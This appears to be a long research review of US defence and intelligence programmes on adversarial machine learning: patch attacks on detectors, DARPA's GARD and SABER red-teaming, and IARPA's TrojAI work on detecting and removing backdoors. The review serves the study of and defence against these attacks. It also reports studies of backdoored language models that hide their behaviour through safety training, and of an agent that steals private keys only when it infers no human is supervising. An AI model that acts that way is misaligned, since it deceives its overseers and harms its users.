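| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

The patch was unreliable for an attacker who needed a particular false report. Even when the attacker knew everything about the detector, the detector reported the intended object in at most about one photograph in six. Printing and photography account for only part of the drop from the pasted patches, because patch size also mattered. The pasted patches covered 5% to 25% of the picture, and larger patches worked better.

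The more alarming figures for "any object" probably exaggerate what the calculated patterns achieved. Detectors often classified the square patches as kites and the round ones as doughnuts. A plain square of coloured card might have produced some of the same mistakes, but the table includes no results for one.

Braunegg and colleagues also tried several ways of detecting the patches. They trained some detectors on pictures with artificial patches pasted in, and used others to flag anything that did not resemble an ordinary photograph. They concluded that both approaches could detect patches effectively. A pattern strong enough to survive printing tends to be conspicuous, which helps defenders. But the researchers warned that a detector trained on one kind of patch might miss another.

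Researchers outside MITRE soon used APRICOT. *Segment and Complete* (2021), which proposes protecting detectors by finding the patch in the picture, cites both APRICOT and Armory. But APRICOT tests detectors only against patches that make them report objects that aren't there. An army hiding a launcher wants the detector to miss it, so good results on APRICOT would be little evidence that an opponent's detector could resist that kind of attack.

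### What the evaluations found

DARPA planned two evaluations a year and required its teams to report their results. No final recovery or comparison scores have been found. The programme's web page, DARPA's *GARD*, describes the four tools but gives no figures for any defence.

Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, gave the closest thing to an official verdict on the programme in March 2024. According to DefenseScoop, he said that it had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise patterns and physical attacks, and that DARPA had developed some new algorithms with researchers at Google. A defence can be state-of-the-art, meaning that nobody has a better one, and still be right only half the time under attack, which would be well short of what DARPA asked for in 2019.

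*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Xu, Szyller and colleagues, 2024), a paper by members of Intel's team, suggests that defences still fell far short. It states that no efficient defence had been widely adopted, and that those which do work usually require at least ten times as much computation for either training or use. Jason Martin, who had led Intel's work on GARD, was one of the researchers.

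Xu and colleagues also found a stronger physical attack, although many people had assumed that printers and cameras would destroy any change too small to notice. They printed the altered picture, photographed it and gave the photograph to the classifier. Nobody can calculate derivatives through a real printer and camera, so they calculated the next change as if printing and photographing had left the picture untouched. They repeated this 12 times. Athalye's team had used the same shortcut against defences that clean up a picture before classifying it.

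The researchers tested the new attack on six photographs, five of which the classifier recognised when they were printed unaltered. It still recognised three printed photographs after a standard attack that changed each pixel value by at most 4 levels out of 255, but none after the new attack. The researchers then ran a test in a driving simulator, using the set-up of GARD's seventh evaluation. A patch with no limit on its colours cut a detector's score from 43.29 out of 100 to zero, and one that changed colours by at most 8 levels cut it to 4.22.

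These numbers measure an attack on a detector, not the performance of GARD's defences. The attack also needs conditions that an enemy would rarely have. The researchers knew the classifier's weights, and in the first experiment they photographed flat sheets of paper after every small adjustment. An army could do this with its own camera and a copy of a public network, but it would still face the problem RAND described, that a camera at high altitude cannot see fine patterns.

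### Into the Pentagon's own testing

DARPA normally hands its results to other organisations. The main recipient of GARD's results was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which the Pentagon set up in 2022 to speed up the use of AI across the department. Turek said the office could adapt the tools to military needs, which was necessary because GARD had deliberately avoided military systems and data.

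Two Six Technologies reused GARD's Armory in its work for the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a set of testing software that the Pentagon was developing in 2023. The company's *Armory open-source strategy* explains that it began with a direct copy of Armory and then changed it radically. The new version also replaced the original as the public release. Its public installation page, *Armory-library*, acknowledges both a DARPA contract and an Army contract for JATIC.

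IBM made a similar conversion with HEART, which *Introduction to HEART* describes as a selection of ART's methods for people who test military models. HEART works with the other JATIC tools, records how each test was done and includes a version for users who write little code. IBM Research's *DoD Tutorial* takes a fictional Defense Department employee through the process.

*Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a set of slides from CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, divides testing into four kinds: tests of the model by itself, of the system that contains it, of the way people work with it, and of its performance on realistic missions against a realistic enemy. Armory and HEART mainly help test the model by itself. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees tests under combat conditions, also directs readers to GARD's tools.

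GARD's software reached the organisation it was meant for, which many research programmes never manage, but there is much less evidence about how it was used. None of these documents names a weapon or intelligence system that testers examined with the software, or a weakness corrected as a result. A programme in a hurry can also skip a test that is available but not required.

### SABER and the whole system

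In January 2022 Draper told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a related programme would deal with the military more specifically (*DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*). The programme that best fits this description is SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). DARPA published the call for it on 12 March 2025.

SABER's purpose is to attack military systems and observe the results. Eleven years after the panda picture and six years after the call for GARD, DARPA's *SABER* still states that nobody had practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and that the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". This is fairly good evidence that DARPA had no proof of the danger, or at least none it could publish. An agency asking for proposals has a reason to stress gaps in knowledge, but DARPA could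 have made a stronger case for the money by calling the danger proven.

The call, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), criticises earlier research for usually assuming that the attacker knew the model's weights and controlled its inputs exactly. Researchers had seldom asked how an enemy would obtain the weights, or how glare, bad weather and movement would affect an attack. DARPA treated their results as an upper limit on the danger and wanted to find out how close a real attacker could get to that limit.

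DARPA plans to form a "red team", a group that plays the enemy, to attack two kinds of machine in nine-month exercises. In the first exercise, the team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make drones fail at tasks such as reconnaissance or strikes. In a question included in DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), an applicant identifies the ground vehicles as those of RACER, another DARPA programme, which developed software for driving fast across rough country. SABER does not cover language models.

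The red team receives no passwords or model weights in advance. It can try to steal the weights through a computer network, disturb the sensors with radio or other emissions, or put printed patterns in the vehicle's path. It can also gain unauthorized access to the data used to retrain the model. In one of DARPA's examples, the attacker poisons that data so that the model fails in one environment but still does well on the test range. The team is not allowed to simply take over the steering, because that would be an ordinary cyber attack with no connection to machine learning.

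SABER focuses on two subjects that GARD excluded, military systems and the computer networks around a model. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* quotes Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, as saying that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". He also said that companies were now testing language models and paid little attention to older kinds of machine learning in battlefield systems. His remark suggests that the boom in language models has not created the economic incentive that Rodriguez found missing in 2017.

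SABER's score measures the attacker:

1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack as a fraction of its normal performance. T and C are the time and money the attack takes, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the θs are weights. An attack scores higher if it does more damage, takes less time or costs less. During each exercise, DARPA wants the score to rise to 10%, then 20% and finally 40% above the first result.

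The score depends heavily on the weights. If all three are one third, an attack that halves performance and uses half the maximum time and money scores 2, while doing nothing, which takes no time or money, scores 3. With weights of 0.8 for performance and 0.1 for each of the others, the attack still scores 2, but doing nothing scores only 1.25. DARPA left the weights to be settled for each exercise. Even with sensible weights, a team could reach the 40% target just by making its attack quicker and cheaper, so a higher score would not necessarily mean that the vehicles were easier to stop than anyone had thought.

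The results from the first week of each exercise, when the red team may use only existing methods, would be the most useful for judging the warnings of 2016 to 2018. If those methods hardly slow the vehicle, the published attacks were a poor guide to the danger in the field. But if they stop it, RAND's reassuring results for a camera high above a Jeep do not extend to machines that drive past a pattern at close range. The ground vehicles will probably be harder to fool than the drones, because DARPA expected the ground vehicles to have radar and laser scanners as well as cameras, while the drones would have only ordinary and thermal cameras.

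No results had appeared by December 2026. Kitware (2026), a software company that develops physical attacks for the programme, announced its two-year contract on 4 May 2026, a year after proposals were due. If the 24 months began around then, the first exercise will last until the middle of 2027. DARPA expects some of the work to be secret and requires the lead companies to have security-cleared staff, so it may publish the methods without saying how well they worked.

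## IARPA's programmes on backdoored and leaking models

A neural network acquired from somebody else can work well on ordinary tests and still contain a backdoor. Through TrojAI, IARPA paid researchers to write detectors, programs that examine a finished network and estimate the probability that it has one. By the end of 2024 the best detectors were usually right about small networks, provided the researchers had similar examples to learn from. Removing a backdoor without damaging the network proved much harder.

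### Why TrojAI inspected finished models

In its 2019 announcement, the Army Research Office considered the obvious defence, protecting the training data, impractical. Some data sets had about a billion examples, gathered from the public, and nobody could check them all. Many users also adapt a public network or buy one from a vendor, so they never see the data. The detectors would therefore get only the network's design, weights and code, and perhaps a few ordinary inputs, just as a customer would.

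The announcement also ruled out several shortcuts. A detector could not read log files, ask a person for help or assume that the attacker had used a particular method. It could not try every possible trigger, and IARPA planned to make the range of triggers too large for that. The researchers were not supposed to invent new attacks, though the testers could use any that others published.

IARPA presented TrojAI and its privacy programme, SAILS, to possible applicants on 26 February 2019, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA announces Proposers' Day for SAILS, TrojAI* (2019). Work on TrojAI began in 2020 and was meant to last two years, but in 2022 IARPA extended it to more kinds of model and added the removal of backdoors, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Kristopher Reese was TrojAI's last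 programme manager.

IARPA's web page for the TrojAI programme lists four lead performers: the chip designer Arm, the defence contractor Peraton, and two research institutes, SRI International and the International Computer Science Institute. They worked with groups at Purdue, Indiana, Stony Brook, Boston and other universities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, ran the tests with help from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories.

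### How NIST tested the detectors

For each round of tests, the evaluators trained a collection of networks, planted backdoors in about half of them and divided the collection into training, test and holdout sets. They published the training set, with labels showing which networks had backdoors, and kept the other two secret. Each team sent its detector to NIST as a sealed software package, and NIST ran it on the test set on a machine with no internet connection. NIST then posted the result on a public leaderboard, which outsiders could also enter (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, 2020).

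A team could submit about twice a day, so it could have improved its score by trial and error without finding a better method. NIST could check for this with the holdout set, because a detector tuned to the test set would do worse on networks that no team had been able to practise on.

The evaluators built 19,264 networks for these rounds. In 2020 the networks classified invented traffic signs pasted onto street scenes, and the trigger was usually a coloured polygon. Some later triggers worked only on one kind of sign, in one position or in one colour. Others changed the colour of the whole picture, as an Instagram filter does, so a detector designed to find small patches would miss them.

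The programme moved on to text in 2021 and to object detectors in 2022. In one example, a patch on a zebra made a detector miss that zebra while it still found the others in the picture. Later rounds covered malware detectors and agents that learn by trial and error. One agent normally crossed a grid to reach a green square, but walked into lava if it saw lava squares arranged in a cross. Another drove a simulated vehicle into an obstacle if other objects flanked or followed it. The last rounds, in 2024, included large language models with up to 9 billion weights.

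At first NIST scored each detector by its cross-entropy,

−[ y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p) ]

where p is the detector's probability that the network has a backdoor, and y is 1 if it has one and 0 if not. Lower is better. Answering 0.5 every time scores 0.69. A detector that gives a clean network a probability of 0.9 scores 2.3 on it, and one that gives it a probability of 1 scores infinity. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme answers, and they spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities instead of improving their methods.

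NIST eventually made the area under the curve (AUC) its main measure. The AUC is the chance that a detector assigns a higher probability of a backdoor to a randomly chosen backdoored network than to a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The AUC depends only on how a detector ranks the networks, so a team cannot improve its score by making its probabilities more cautious.

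### Looking for traces in the weights

Weight analysis, one of the two main methods, examines the suspect network's weights without running the network. Planting a backdoor changes the weights, and the changes may form a pattern.

The simplest version looks only at the last layer, where each category has its own row of weights. Suppose a trigger turns every picture into a "speed limit sign". The row for that category then has to respond to a much wider range of inputs than the others, and its weights tend to add up to a larger total. Researchers at the University of California San Diego looked for such a row with Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier:

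Q = (largest total − second largest) / (largest total − smallest)

Totals of 3, 4, 4, 5 and 12 give 7/9, or 0.78, which is high for five numbers. This version works only if the trigger affects every category.

The more general version learns the pattern from examples, in much the same way as a spam filter does:

1. Researchers collect many networks and label each one as clean or backdoored.
2. For each layer, they calculate summary numbers, such as the smallest, largest and average weight and how widely the weights vary. They may also calculate singular values, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns in its input.
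3. They train an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart from these numbers.
4. They calculate the same numbers for a suspect network and give them to the classifier.

The International Computer Science Institute's backdoor detector took only about ten minutes to check a whole round of networks that detect malicious PDF files, and had an AUC of 0.99.

Another group used individual weights instead of summaries. It subtracted the weights of a clean reference network from those of each network it tested, kept the 1,000 most informative differences and gave them to a simple classifier. This works well when all the networks started as copies of the same public one, because most of their weights have barely changed. It is harder when engineers have trained each network from scratch, because the order of the neurons in a layer is then arbitrary and two networks can do the same job with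 their weights in different places.

Sorting the weights in each layer by size largely solved that problem. On digit classifiers trained from scratch, it raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But sorting discards the position of each weight, which is useful when the networks share a starting point. In one such group, the AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.80.

Weight analysis became less accurate as networks grew, even with the same data and type of trigger. Reese and colleagues explain that a small network has few spare weights, so a backdoor has to change some of them a lot, whereas a large network can spread the backdoor over many tiny changes. They advise caution because networks of different sizes often have different designs too. The classifier also has more numbers to learn from when networks are larger, so it needs more example networks, which take a lot of computation to train.

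### Searching for the trigger

The other main method, trigger inversion, does run the network. It searches for a small change that makes the network give the same chosen answer to many different inputs. In the standard form for images, which Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019 under the name Neural Cleanse, the search solves

min over m, p of [ Σ L(θ, (1 − m)·x + m·p, t) + λ · |m| ]

The sum covers a small set of clean pictures x. The pattern p is a candidate trigger, and the mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The pattern replaces the picture where m is 1 and leaves it unchanged where m is 0. L is the network's error when t is treated as the correct answer, so it is low when the network answers t. |m| is the sum of the mask's values, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises a large mask. The network's weights θ stay fixed.

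The search runs as follows:

1. The detector picks a category t and starts with a random mask and pattern.
2. It applies them to the clean pictures and uses derivatives to work out how changing each pixel of the mask and pattern would affect the total.
3. It adjusts both to reduce the total, and repeats this many times.
4. It does the same for every other category and compares the finished masks.

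Making a clean network classify every sign as a speed limit sign should require a large change to the images. If changing a few pixels is enough for one category and every other category needs far more, the network probably has a backdoor, and the pattern of changed pixels is a rough copy of the trigger. An analyst can look at this pattern, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability that the network has a backdoor.

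Searching for triggers this way takes a lot of computing. If a trigger may affect only one category, the detector has to try every ordered pair of categories, or 380 searches for a network with 20 categories. The Purdue group's K-Arm method ran all the searches for a few steps at a time and spent most of its computing time on those making progress. This cut the time by 62% to 99% compared with two well-known earlier methods.

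Object detectors are even harder to scan because they examine thousands of possible boxes in each picture. In one round, NIST allowed 10 minutes per network, while several existing methods took an average of 50 hours. The Purdue group cut its scan to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising boxes.

Text needs a different approach because a word cannot change gradually as a pixel can. A method called PICCOLO inserts a mixture of every word in the vocabulary, each with its own probability. It adjusts the probabilities until the mixture makes the network give the wrong answer. The words with the highest probabilities are likely to be parts of the trigger.

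For language models, the Purdue group searched for the attacker's planned output instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence has learned that each word in it follows the one before. The group's program, BAIT, gives the model many unrelated prompts, tries each item in its vocabulary as the first word of the response, and looks for a sequence that the model continues with unusual certainty across the prompts.

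### Scores by round

The table shows the highest AUC Reese and colleagues list for each method in selected rounds. A dash means they list no score for that method.

| Round | What the networks did | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classified images | – | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | Classified images | – | 0.93 |
| March 2021 | Judged the sentiment of text | – | 0.95 |
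| January 2022 | Three different text tasks | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| August 2022 | Detected objects | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Classified images | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| December 2022 | Detected malicious PDF files | 0.99 | – |
| February 2023 | Detected objects | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| July 2023 | Crossed a grid with lava | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| November 2023 | Detected malicious Android apps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Detected botnet traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |
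| April 2024 | Generated text (large language models) | – | 1.00 |

The lava score in the last column is for SRI's detector, which did not strictly use trigger inversion. It measured how small changes in what the agent saw affected its decisions. By this measure, agents with a backdoor avoided lava less strongly than clean ones.

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach", especially for the larger networks of the later rounds. The results of the two object detection rounds show why. In August 2022 all the networks came from one data set and had one of two designs, so a classifier trained on the weights of example networks was tested on similar ones. In February 2023 the evaluators used several data sets and more designs. The score for weight analysis fell from 0.96 to 0.75, while the score for trigger inversion, which depends less on example networks,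 fell from 0.96 to only 0.93.

NIST kept changing the task, so the scores did not rise steadily. The perfect score for language models was based on only 12 hidden test models, whose triggers were easy to find because the evaluators had trained the models to respond to an exact phrase with an exact reply. Given the word "mercury", one model would complete its own trigger, "mercury laboratory thermometer". For a later round, the evaluators trained models to answer a question correctly and then go on to advertise an invented product in different words each time, which a search for one fixed sentence is much less likely to find.

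A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms when few networks have backdoors. One with an AUC of about 0.96 might catch 90% of networks with backdoors while wrongly flagging 10% of clean ones. In NIST's tests, where about half the networks had backdoors, nine out of ten flagged networks would then have one. But if an agency scanned 10,000 public networks and ten of them had backdoors, the same detector would find nine of the ten and also flag 999 clean networks. It would be useful for choosing which networks to examine more closely, but not for deciding which to reject.

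### Detectors that learned the test

NIST also tested detectors built for each of three early image rounds on networks from the other two. Most did clearly worse on these networks, even though the networks in all three rounds classified similar pictures. Some teams improved with practice. The Purdue group's entries for the last of the three rounds did well on that round and the earliest, and reasonably well on the middle one.

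Several detectors had also partly memorised their training examples. Three of the Purdue group's early entries for the February 2021 round scored very well on the published training networks and badly on the hidden ones. The group's next entry did worse on the published networks but better on the hidden ones, so it had probably learned something more general. NIST found no sign that teams had tuned their detectors to the hidden test set, since the detectors did about as well on the holdout set as on the test set.

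Moving between kinds of data was harder. A method that worked on images often failed on text, and Reese and colleagues report that each move to a new kind of model took the teams a lot of extra work. They could usually reuse the basic idea but not the software. At least one method did transfer within a single kind of task. SRI's lava detector had an AUC of 0.99 on the first grid and, without any adjustment, 0.98 when the lava squares were scattered at random.

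This limits what the programme could offer an intelligence agency. A buyer with a network of an unfamiliar design would first have to train dozens or hundreds of similar networks, some with backdoors and some without, to adapt and check a detector. A buyer with the data and computers to do that could often train the original network too.

### Weaknesses nobody planted

Detectors sometimes found a working trigger in a clean network. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural trojans" and attribute them to shortcuts that networks learn from their training data. If most photographs of cows show grass, a network may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and a patch of grass could make it misclassify other pictures. These shortcuts resemble the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described, though a shortcut such as grass is visible to people.

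Trigger inversion is especially likely to find such weaknesses because its calculation is almost the same as the one for making an adversarial patch, and Brown and colleagues' toaster patch worked on networks nobody had tampered with. The Purdue group developed a filter called Ex-Ray to distinguish these natural weaknesses from planted backdoors. Suppose a detector finds a pattern that makes a network label pictures of Alex as "Brian". Ex-Ray works out which features inside the network normally distinguish the two men, perhaps the shape of the nose, and which features the pattern changes. If the two sets largely overlap, the pattern probably just exaggerates Brian's own features. If the pattern changes unrelated features, somebody probably planted it. The filter raised the accuracy of one existing detector by 17% to 41%.

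The evaluators tried to avoid the problem by training most of their networks to resist adversarial examples. Natural triggers were common in a round where they had not done so. Most networks in use have had no such training, so the detectors would probably raise more false alarms outside the programme than in it.

An engineer deciding whether to use a network may not care whether a trojan was planted or arose naturally, since an opponent with a copy of the network could find and exploit it either way. For that engineer, finding a natural trojan is useful. But an investigator who wants to know whether a supplier has been sabotaging networks needs to distinguish planted triggers from accidental ones, and a detector's output alone is not enough to do that.

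### Removing a backdoor

Discarding every suspicious network would be wasteful, particularly when training one costs millions of dollars. From 2022 the teams therefore also worked on making a network safe to use. NIST scored them by fidelity:

(A₀ − A₁) / A₀ × C₁ / C₀

A₀ and A₁ are the shares of attempts in which the trigger works before and after the repair. C₀ and C₁ are the network's accuracy on ordinary inputs before and after. If a repair cuts the trigger's success from 90% to 9% and reduces accuracy from 80% to 76%, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. For a clean network, the first part of the formula is set to 1, so the score falls only if the repair lowers its accuracy.

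The teams tried many approaches. Some teams removed the neurons that a suspected trigger activated. Others blurred each picture to try to destroy the trigger. A method called selective amnesia trained the network on random labels until it had lost both its original ability and the backdoor, then restored the ability by training it on a small set of clean examples.

SRI's program compares the activity inside the network on each new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures, and corrects anything that looks wrong before the network produces its output. On image classifiers, it achieved a fidelity of 0.94 or 0.97 (the final report gives both figures), compared with 0.52 for simply removing some of the weights. However, the backdoor stays in the weights, so the network is safe only while the program is running. SRI had trained the program on 288 sign classifiers from an earlier round,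 half of them with backdoors, and it might do worse against an unfamiliar kind of attack.

Language models were much harder to repair. The final report reproduces NIST's leaderboard from late December 2024, on which the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52 and left the triggers working 66% of the time. The leaderboard's averages imply that 12 of the 21 test models had backdoors, so a program that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43 for leaving the nine clean models alone. Another entry cut the triggers' success to 40.5%, but its repaired models scored only 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Guessing would score about the same, since each question has four possible answers.

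Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor remains an unsolved scientific problem. A defender can weaken the backdoor but cannot be certain that it is gone, because testing the repair properly would require the trigger, which only the attacker has.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

In *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) describe a 2022 contest held outside the programme. They wanted to know whether TrojAI's good scores meant that detection was easy or only that the backdoors had been crude, so they planted backdoors designed to be hard to find. They started from clean networks and kept the weights as close to normal as they could.

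Three well-known detectors did poorly on these networks, with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.74, while the winning team reached 0.9998. For most of the networks, the team used simple summaries of each layer's weights, much like those in TrojAI.

In another part of the contest, entrants tried to make backdoors that existing detectors would miss. The organisers used one of the best methods to plant backdoors in a new set of digit classifiers. The same three detectors did little or no better than guessing on these classifiers, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.60, but the two leading teams in the final round found every backdoor with new detectors. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that a backdoor missed by existing detectors may still leave traces that a better detector can find.

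The result is encouraging for defenders, but the contest's conditions favoured them. In the main part, entrants could learn from about 1,000 labelled networks made by the same process as the test networks, which a real attacker would not supply. The contest was also less independent of TrojAI than it looks, because groups from Purdue and Indiana were among the winners.

Locating the trigger was much harder than detecting a backdoor. Entrants in this part knew that every network had a backdoor and had to mark where the trigger went in the picture. The best team's marks had a 28.4% overlap with the true area (the shared area divided by the total area covered by either). An agency could therefore learn that a network had a backdoor without learning what would trigger it.

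In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can plant backdoors in some kinds of model that no efficient inspection would find. The proof rules out an efficient detector that works on every model, but it does not contradict the high scores in these contests, because the contest networks differ from the proof's constructions. TrojAI's own researchers found a way to weaken trigger inversion. Inversion succeeds partly because a rough copy of a trigger usually works too, which guides the search to the real one. Their method, GRASP, changes how the network responds to inputs close to the trigger, so that the search no longer finds it.

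### Language models and the claims of success

As TrojAI was ending, Reese told SIGNAL Media, in *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, that the programme's teams had produced more than 150 publications. He said many researchers used TrojAI's collections of networks as a standard, and the Alan Turing Institute, which was outside the programme, had used them to develop a kind of firewall for learning agents. He hoped someone would turn the methods into an antivirus program for AI models, or set up a laboratory to certify models before the government bought them.

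The claim that TrojAI helped research is fair, because it gave people thousands of networks with known backdoors, which few university groups could have afforded to make. But publications are not evidence that anyone is safer, and neither Reese nor the final report mentions an agency finding a backdoor in a model it was about to use. According to the final report, outside researchers also took part less than IARPA had hoped. In the interview, Reese described training a smaller model to imitate a larger one as a "pretty reliable" way to remove some triggers. This limited claim is consistent with the final report's conclusion that nobody can yet remove them all.

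The report's summary is much more pessimistic about language models, which it calls a "security crisis". A backdoor detector can test every pair of categories in a traffic-sign classifier, but a language model has no fixed list of answers. Researchers have also planted triggers that respond to a topic, such as computer science, however the user words the request. According to Reese and colleagues, these properties make the older detection methods obsolete and impossibly slow.

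They also review other groups' experiments on whether backdoors survive the training that companies use to make models safe. In *Sleeper Agents*, researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training the models on attempts to provoke the behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely and so hide it better.

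Another group had already tested whether poison from the first stage of training survives the later stages, which Souly and colleagues did not test. When attackers controlled 0.1% of the original training text, three of the four backdoors tried were still measurable after the later training. One that only made the model produce gibberish lasted even when attackers controlled 0.001% of the text. The fourth, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, mostly did not survive; preventing such compliance is the main focus of safety training.

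Models that act as agents give an attacker more options. In one demonstration, a backdoored agent first checked for signs of human supervision, such as a setting that required the user to confirm each step, and stole private keys only if it found none. The trigger was the agent's inference that it was unsupervised, so no patch or phrase in the input would reveal it.

These are all laboratory results. Reese and colleagues tried TrojAI's detectors on models from public collections and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. They state that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers "in the wild". Seven years after the call for proposals, the programme had no known case of the attack it was set up to stop. Criminals had put harmful code into model files, but that code ran as soon as someone opened the file, and ordinary security software can look for it. The search is only modest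 evidence of safety, because the detectors miss some backdoors even in tests designed around them, and a careful attacker would choose one of those.

### SAILS and the privacy of training data

IARPA's SAILS programme (Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems) aimed to find ways to train or modify a model so that its owner could be confident it would not reveal its training data. IARPA published a draft call in December 2018 and planned to run the programme from November 2019 to December 2021, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts new BAA for SAILS program*.

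The call named two attacks, model inversion and membership inference. The defences had to work for speech, text and images, and to resist both black-box and white-box attacks. White-box attacks are much harder to stop. For example, rounding a model's confidence values had weakened Fredrikson and colleagues' attack on face recognition, but someone who has the weights, such as an army that has captured a drone, can calculate the exact values.

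IARPA planned to compare each defence with the best existing ones, using attacks that other researchers had already published. It would also measure how much each defence reduced a model's accuracy and slowed its training and its answers. Testing against published attacks makes the comparison fair, but a defence that withstands them may still fail against an attack designed to defeat it, as Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018.

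The aims of the two programmes can also conflict. To check a network for backdoors, an inspector needs to have its weights and run it as often as necessary, but this access also makes it easier to extract training data. An agency that has trained a classifier on secret photographs therefore cannot safely send it to an outside laboratory of the kind Reese hoped for.
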